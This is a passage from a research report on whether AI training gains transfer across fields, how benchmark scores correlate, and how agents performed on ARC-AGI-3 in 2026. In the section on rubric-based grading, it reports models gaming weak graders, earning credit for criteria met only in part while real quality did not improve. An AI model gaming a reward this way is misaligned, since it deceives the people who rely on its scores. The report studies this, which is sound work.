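| One type of Manufactoria puzzle | 128 | 0% | 100% | Sun and colleagues |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues studied models trained with rewards only for complete success, and tested them mostly on familiar kinds of problem that the base models could already solve occasionally. New abilities appeared in studies where the base model almost always failed and the researchers gave it extra help, such as partial credit, more attempts or a few worked solutions. Cai and colleagues supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems per round of training, and the share of problems their models could solve in 256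 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary training. Some of the new ability may therefore have come from the worked solutions.

Training can also add some abilities while removing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable while others became unsolvable. A model trained only on problems it had initially failed scored higher than the base model when both had 256 attempts.

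These models are small, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their training was short compared with what leading companies can run. A base model seems unlikely to have found the unfamiliar code behind OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a thousand attempts, but nobody outside the company can test this.

### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved as much in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried more of their improvement over to other tasks than models trained by imitation, which often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

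Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of their scores, in percent.

| What the test covers | Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
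|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine | HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The gain in medicine was only 2.6 points, compared with 15.1 in science and 27.4 in mathematics. The large gain in planning probably has a different cause. Base models often give answers in the wrong form, so a model that scores 10.7 could improve a lot just by learning to answer the question.

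That one planning test also has a large effect on the study's overall measure, which is the average relative gain on other reasoning tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues report a ratio of about 80 percent. Without the planning test, their scores give a ratio of about 15 percent.

Later work makes the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation less clear. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. In *ROSS* (2026), a model that imitated its own correct mathematics answers improved on every programming and instruction-following test in the study. The harm from imitation may therefore come from copying another model's style, which moves a model further from what it already does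 well.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training tasks and the scoring method separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, scored by an exact checker, and another on open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
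|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics helped much less with conversation and not at all with science. These results offer some support for broad improvement, since training without exact answers improved results in fields that have them. But they also suggest that the model learned little specific to mathematics from the mathematics training. Most of the gain came within the first 1,000 prompts.

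Transfer is easier to find between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 programming tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points. On one of them, made up of software projects that take hours, the model completed five of 20 tasks after training, up from one. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a model to haggle over prices in one setting raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but transfer to other kinds of negotiation was generally smaller.

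Training can hurt performance where tasks look alike but need different approaches. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on visual puzzles sometimes taught a default strategy that was wrong for other puzzles, and that geometry was the least useful category to train on.

Work that spans several fields, like judging the contaminated site, also requires a model to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues got better results with a model trained on programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60 to 70 percent of some problems that combined features it had practised separately, but almost none that needed a new idea.

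Practice on multi-part problems seems to help models solve problems with more parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a small model's accuracy on three-part ones from 40 to 69 percent. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend this skill to problems with more parts only if the model had already seen examples of two-part problems.

### Grading with written criteria

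Where no exact checker exists, developers can write a list of criteria and have a language model grade each answer against it. In an invented example, an answer to a question about chest pain might gain three points for advising emergency care and one for asking about medication, and lose three for suggesting an unsafe dose. Training then works as before, with the total as the score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining such criteria with exact checks worked better than using either alone.

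Direct practice of this kind can greatly raise a model's scores in the field it practises. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model practised on 10,000 writing tasks graded by written criteria, and its score on WritingBench rose from 33.7 to 67.4. Another copy practised on 10,000 multiple-choice law questions, which have exact answers, and its score on LawBench rose from 41.8 to 60.8.

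There is weaker evidence that gains from training on written criteria carry over. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on graded science answers raised accuracy on 198 difficult science questions from 33.5 to 38.8 percent, a gain of about ten questions.

The grader can also be wrong, and training teaches the model to exploit its mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models grade the results. With a weak grader, scores rose during training, but the stronger models did not confirm the improvement. The weak grader gave answers full credit for criteria they met only in part, or for things they only implied. A better grader reduced the problem but did not remove it.

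Even with good graders, answers became more thorough but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the criteria were incomplete. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every false statement it should avoid, so an answer can meet the criteria and still contain errors.

### Three explanations of broad improvement

When a new model improves at law, medicine and writing all at once, skills learned in one field may have carried over to the others. It's also possible that the developer trained the model separately in each field, or that the model learned general habits, such as planning an answer, checking it and using the required format, that help with almost any task. Companies rarely publish their lists of training tasks, so outsiders can't tell from the improvement alone which explanation is right.

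An experiment could separate them. Researchers would use reinforcement learning to train one copy of a base model on law and give other copies the same amount of practice in different fields, increasing the amount in stages. Another copy would get no reinforcement learning, only detailed instructions and worked examples for planning and checking its answers. Lawyers would then grade all the copies on new cases, without knowing which copy wrote which answer. The cases would include the relevant statutes, so that a lack of stored facts would not hide an improvement in reasoning.

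| Result | True transfer | Separate training | Better habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in every field except law | Law improves, most after practice in fields with similar problems | Law hardly improves | Law improves by a similar amount whichever fields the model practised |
| More practice outside law | Law keeps improving | Law hardly improves | Improvement soon stops |
| Instructions and examples without training | Small part of the gain | Small part of the gain | Most of the gain |

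Several results are consistent with the gains coming from better habits. Yin and colleagues got similar gains in mathematics from very different practice. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model practised predicting how a computer's command line would respond, and became 5 to 11.8 points better at predicting three other software environments. Those gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems too soon for the model to have learned much about how each environment works. The researchers, however, see the gains as evidence of general knowledge. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed how likely their model was to use words such as "but" and "so", which often introduce a correction or a conclusion.

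However, habits can't explain everything. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training a model to choose the best of several mathematics answers also helped it choose between programs, but training it on programs hardly helped with mathematics. If the model had learned a general habit of careful comparison from programs, that habit should have helped with mathematics too. The programming tests may have been too unreliable to teach it, as the researchers partly suspect.

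The explanations imply different results from further training. Gains from better habits should shrink even if they reach every field, because a model needs to learn to check its work only once. Separate training can continue for much longer, but it reaches a field only when somebody has collected tasks and found a reliable way to grade them. AI would then pass experts in most fields at roughly the same time only if developers could build good graders for all of them at roughly the same time. True transfer would remove that condition, but so far the evidence for it is strongest between very similar tasks.

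## What correlations between benchmarks show

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A model that leads in mathematics, for example, will probably also be near the top in programming and law. This pattern suggests broad improvement, and researchers have measured it with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. These methods measure how closely scores on different tests correlate across models, but not how those scores compare with people's.

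### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose that four models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 40 |

A researcher first standardises the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D's 70 in mathematics is 15 points above the average, and the standard deviation is about 11.2, so the standardised score is 1.34. To find the correlation between two tests, the researcher then multiplies each model's two standardised scores together and averages the products over all the models. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. In this table, mathematics has a correlation of 0.8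 with each of the other tests, and law and programming have a correlation of 0.4 with each other.

The next step is to look for the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component, and here it is

first component = 0.64 × mathematics + 0.54 × law + 0.54 × programming

Each standardised test has a variance of 1, which makes 3 in total. The first component has a variance of about 2.35, so it accounts for 2.35 / 3, or 78 percent, of the variation in the table. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, a good approximation is

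share of variation = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With three tests and an average correlation of 0.67, this also gives 78 percent. Three uncorrelated tests would give only a third. So the share is largely another way of stating the average correlation.

Factor analysis is a related method that uses only the variation that tests share, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those for components. With either method, researchers call a dimension a general factor when it dominates and every test contributes to it positively. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models for comparison, one in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability and one in which all benchmarks measure the same ability.

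Human test scores lie between these extremes. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. For the journal version of the study, they collected 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge all correlated positively with one another, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. Models with more parameters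 tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

Ilić and Gignac distinguish a general factor from a high level of ability. People at every level show a general factor, including those who score poorly on all the tests, so a group of weak models could show one too. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, their term for skill that comes from training on similar material. Chollet draws much the same distinction between intelligence and skill.

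Later studies found similar patterns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how closely models' rankings on one benchmark matched their rankings on another. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If models were narrow specialists, we would expect a much larger gap.

However, Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. A comparison that includes both GPT-2 XL (2019) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will show high correlations between almost any two tests, because the newer model is better at practically everything.

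### Did reasoning models weaken it?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but most had results on only some of the 14 benchmarks. Krakauer grouped the models into four periods and analysed those with scores on MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

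| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent coincided with the release of models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering. But the last period includes only four models. The differences among four models can form at most three components, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

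The fall between the two middle periods is somewhat better supported. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to companies choosing different designs and specialities. Part of the fall may have come from scores bunching together, which lowers correlations because small random differences matter more. The third period was half as long as the second, so its models were probably closer in ability, and some of their scores were approaching the maximum. With all 22 models pooled, the first component still accounted for 93 percent of the variation on the original four benchmarks.

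Krakauer also describes a possible second dimension separating "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". Reasoning models did especially well on MATH and on GPQA's graduate science questions, while MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval were on the recall side. If this dimension is real, search and memory contribute to different scores, and a company could scale one without getting the full benefit of the other.

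The evidence for it is weak. Krakauer randomly reassigned each test's scores among the models and compared the resulting components with the original ones. In all seven analyses, the first component was larger than chance would produce, but the second was not. The last period had only four models, too few for this check. The labels are also imprecise, since solving a school mathematics problem or writing a short program takes more than recall.

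Krakauer then removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to about zero. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, whether or not there are trade-offs. The remaining correlation of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA is more informative because the arithmetic does not force it.

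### Release date, size and prediction

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a larger and more recent analysis, using a leaderboard from July 2026. Zhu treated each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration. Of 421 configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which are meant to resemble paid work. Among these 96, the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores.

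To find out how much of this came from newer models being better, Zhu estimated the expected score for each release date and analysed how far each configuration scored above or below it. In a factor analysis of the shared variation, the first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore seems to explain only part of the general factor, since models that are unusually good at one test for their release date also tend to be unusually good at others.

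Model size could be another common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tasks in that data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size. This somewhat supports the broad outcome, because a model with more parameters can store more, and the extra capacity appears to have raised scores on many tasks. But larger models usually also train on more data and use more computation, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of memory.

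Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's score on a test it has not taken. Zhu hid one benchmark, estimated the factors from the other 11, and used them to predict the hidden scores. On the four benchmarks related to work, a model's simple average on the other tests predicted 77 percent of the variation, and three factors predicted 81 percent. The three factors also did better than the simple average on seven of the other eight benchmarks.

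These results come from linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the single average predicted better than the three factors. The usual check against random data also found only one factor. So a second or third factor probably contains some useful information, but a model's average already predicts its rank well on most tests of this kind.

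### Tests that the factor predicts poorly

Most of these benchmarks are exams, programming tasks or other work that a model can do in text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, first confirmed the usual result, with one factor accounting for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular mental abilities:

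- In Raven's matrices, the player works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid.
- In a test of spatial working memory, the player looks for hidden tokens by opening boxes, and loses points for reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
- In a card-sorting test, the player infers a hidden rule from feedback and has to notice when it changes.

The models' overall results on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation for the picture version of Raven's matrices was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to measure this precisely, though a low correlation is plausible because nearly all the standard benchmarks use text.

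People and models also found different things difficult. People averaged 81 percent on the pictures and about 44 percent on a text version, while the models generally did better with text. In the box test, people mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves. Their average rose from 0.90 to 0.98, out of a possible 1, when they could see a record of those moves. The models always had this record but had trouble using the information they were given. Several scored close to zero on the harder picture version, and GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one condition when the researchers added a text description to the pictures.

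### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension explains most of the variation, a single number can summarise a model. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Few models have taken the same tests, so the index has to estimate how difficult each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

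expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI fits all three to the known scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has an index of 150. A model needs at least four usable scores to receive an index.

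Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still separate models differently. In Epoch AI's comparison, WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula assumes that each model has a single level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, say that this is not literally true and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still worked well on their data, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81 percent of the variation on average. It did worse where companies seemed to have specialised. Claude models, for example, beat their predicted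 scores on software repairs and fell short on a test involving images.

The index is useful for following overall progress, but it cannot show whether models improve equally fast in every field. If models master mathematics years before law, the method gives the mathematics benchmarks a low difficulty and the law benchmarks a high one. A single index can then fit both sets of scores, and the delay appears as a difference in test difficulty. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one company's models are relatively strong in mathematics, but not that models are improving faster in mathematics than in other fields.

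Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI, not for people. A rating of 150 therefore does not correspond to any level of human expertise. A highly specialised system may also get a low rating even if it is excellent in its own field.

### One ability or many trained together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* split the data behind the index into components to see what a single number leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely larger than chance would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern of high scores on tasks where a model operates a computer or completes a series of steps, and low scores on images and advanced mathematics. The five models with the most of this second component were all versions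 of Claude.

This pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming agents at the time. By May 2026, the newer Claude models were still unusually good at software engineering, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. A company can apparently change its models' profile of strengths, although the scores don't show how.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, since models that were good at agentic programming were not automatically good at advanced mathematics.

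The deep explanation resembles true transfer, and the contingent one resembles separate training in each field. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose three companies start with identical models that score 50 on one test and 0 on another. The first company spends $1 million on training for each test, the second spends $2 million and the third spends $3 million. Every million adds ten points on the test it was spent on and none on the other. The models will then score 60, 70 and 80 on the first test and 10, 20 and 30 on the second. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though training for one test didn't help with the other.

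### Why correlation says nothing about level

Now suppose that human experts score 50 on both tests.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Human experts | 50 | 50 |

All three models are superhuman on the first test and below human level on the second, yet their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on both. The correlation between the tests is therefore 1, and the general factor accounts for all the variation. Standardising subtracts each test's average, so the standardised scores can't be used to compare the models with people. Adding 50 points to every model's score on the second test would make all three superhuman on both tests without changing the correlation.

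Models can also be broadly superhuman when the correlation between benchmarks is low. If three models scored 90, 92 and 94 on one test and 94, 92 and 90 on another, the correlation would be −1, but all three would still be far ahead of experts who scored 50 on both.

The same problem affects timing. The first model in the table is already ahead of the experts on the first test, but if each new model gains ten points on both tests, only the sixth will pass them on the second. With one new model a year, AI would pass the experts on the second test at least five years after the first. If AI becomes superhuman only in narrow tasks, we would expect delays like this between fields where answers are easy to check and fields where they are not. Finding a perfect general factor would not show whether such a delay exists.

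A strong general factor rules out the possibility that each model excels at only one thing, as AlphaZero's separate networks do. A model's results in some fields then help predict how it will rank against other models in the rest. But a strong factor is only weak evidence for the broad outcome, because companies that sell general-purpose models have reason to improve them in many fields whichever outcome is true. If a strong factor has a probability of 0.95 under the broad outcome and 0.8 under the narrow one, finding it raises the probability of the broad outcome from 50 to about 54 percent.

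The choice of benchmarks weakens the evidence further. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. One reason for such a bias is that benchmarks need scoring rules, which are easiest to write where answers are easy to check. Work whose quality becomes clear only after years, such as managing a company or treating a chronic illness, is therefore likely to be missing. If AI becomes superhuman only in narrow tasks, models would fall behind experts in this kind of work, and no analysis of the included benchmarks could detect the gap.

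## Tests made of unfamiliar problems

To find out how well a model does without practice, testers need problems unlike anything in its training data. If scaling memory and search makes AI superhuman only in narrow tasks, the model should do worse than people who are also new to these problems, except perhaps where it can easily check its answers.

### Keeping a test unfamiliar

The simplest precaution is to keep the questions secret, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, therefore keeps several sets of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games in the newest test. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games. It does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because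 developers can tune their systems to those games.

Tuning can greatly affect scores. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness tuned to public games, scored 97.1 percent on one game and 0 percent on another.

Testers can also write a new version of an old test and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. This is good evidence that they had not memorised particular problems, but it doesn't show that they could solve an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the new problems were similar to the old ones.

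Even secret questions give little protection when a developer can produce close imitations of them, as the first two ARC-AGI tests show. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could get around the secrecy. A model invents and solves similar puzzles, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, a secret one will probably resemble something the model has practised.

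The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The ARC-AGI tests assign those colours to the numbers 3 and 6, but the prompt did not mention the colours or ARC-AGI.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen steeply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's annual competition scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small can hold little general knowledge, so its skill is probably specific to these puzzles.

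### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the coloured shapes are, what the actions do or how to win.

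In an invented example, one key moves a blue square to the right. Touching a yellow shape turns the square green, which lets it pass through a green wall. Reaching a white ring beyond the wall ends the level. The player has to work out these rules by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The designers try to make all previous knowledge useless except a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also check that the games differ from one another. If a single program can solve two games and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games are probably too similar. They also check that a computer acting at random for up to a million steps does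 not win any level after the first.

These checks make it unlikely that a system could pass by storing solutions or pressing keys blindly. But all the games share the same grid, similar controls and the same level structure, so a system can still practise exploring games of this kind.

### Scoring against first-time players

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25 percent of the credit. This follows from squaring the ratio:

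credit for a level = (baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 4 percent. An agent with a very low score may therefore have finished some levels, but slowly. An agent that matches the baseline on every level of every game scores 100 percent.

The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public set.

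Counting actions penalises blind trial and error but leaves out most of the effort of thinking. The foundation doesn't count reasoning or tool use as actions, so an agent may consider millions of plans before pressing one key. The human testers attempted about nine games in an hour and a half.

### The scores of 2026

The table's early ARC Prize-verified scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and its September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table also includes OpenAI's own experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The alternative preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compresses old parts of the conversation.

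| 2026 | System | Test set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | Standard | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Preserves reasoning | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Preserves reasoning | 99.9% |

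The early failures had causes besides slow play. ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of games and reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent on the semi-private set, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18 percent. The models often recognized what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and sometimes they failed to abandon a wrong idea.

By September, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. By the definition of superhuman used here, it was superhuman at these games compared with typical first-time players when the number of actions was limited. It would not be if the limit were on money, since the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55.

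Scores have kept rising. Faisal reports that in the December 4 results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, presumably on the semi-private set again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

### What Sol had been forgetting

OpenAI ran its July experiment because it could not make sense of Sol's results. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it could hardly play simple puzzle games. Part of the reason was that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

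OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and summarized material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to start from scratch at every turn. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which models using the official harness had never passed the first.

The experiment did not change Sol's weights, so it gives unusually direct evidence that keeping memory during an unfamiliar task improves performance on it. The memory held Sol's own conclusions about the game it was playing, which no training data could have supplied. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize evidently accepted the argument, since it now publishes results with both kinds of harness.

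### Turning experience into rules

ARC Prize attributes much of Astra's success to how it recorded what it learned. Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its position and planning its moves. A few lines of these notes can replace a long history of grids. In one game, they listed the level, the direction a central piece was pointing, the lengths of several moving parts and the controls that changed them.

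Some developers have their agents write the game's rules as a program. Zeng and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, in which a model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change the objects. The model tests this program against the game so far and uses it to plan its moves.

In another invented example, an agent has pressed the same key five times. A blue square moved right the first four times but stayed still the fifth time, when a grey cell was beside it. The rule "this key moves the blue square right" explains only four of the five results. Adding "unless a grey cell is in the way" explains all five. The agent can therefore reject the first rule by checking its records, without using another action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict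 that may not use actions on a theory until the theory reproduces everything recorded so far. Retrodict scored 99.9 percent on the public set at a cost of $654.

Once the program is accurate, the agent can search in it. With five keys, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten key presses. A computer can try all of them in the program, and only the ten presses the agent then makes in the real game count. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to find the rules while playing a game for the first time, whereas AlphaZero had the rules from the start and MuZero needed millions of games.

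Agents can also do this with modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run offline on a single graphics card within nine hours. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which survive when its context window fills up. Recording rejected ideas is useful because an agent that forgets them may test them again.

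Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Frieder concluded that the result depended on many choices about design, computation and training, none of which was enough by itself.

How an agent searches its records also affects how many tokens it uses. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report research on a system that kept its whole history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. It scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

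### How much of the ability comes from the harness?

The gap between Astra's two scores has led some commentators to credit the software around it. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin also notes that with preserved reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored only 62.7 percent at maximum effort.

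But the harness contains no information about the games. It mainly keeps the model from losing its earlier reasoning, which human players can remember. A person who forgot after each move why they had made it would also do badly. The higher score is therefore arguably fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because outsiders cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries forward.

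The model also made a large difference. With the standard harness on the semi-private set, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra, less than two months later, scored 62.7 percent. Sol reached only 38.3 percent even when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and ran it on public games, which seem to have been easier for it. Stronger models also made better use of retrieved passages in some of the studies of external stores.

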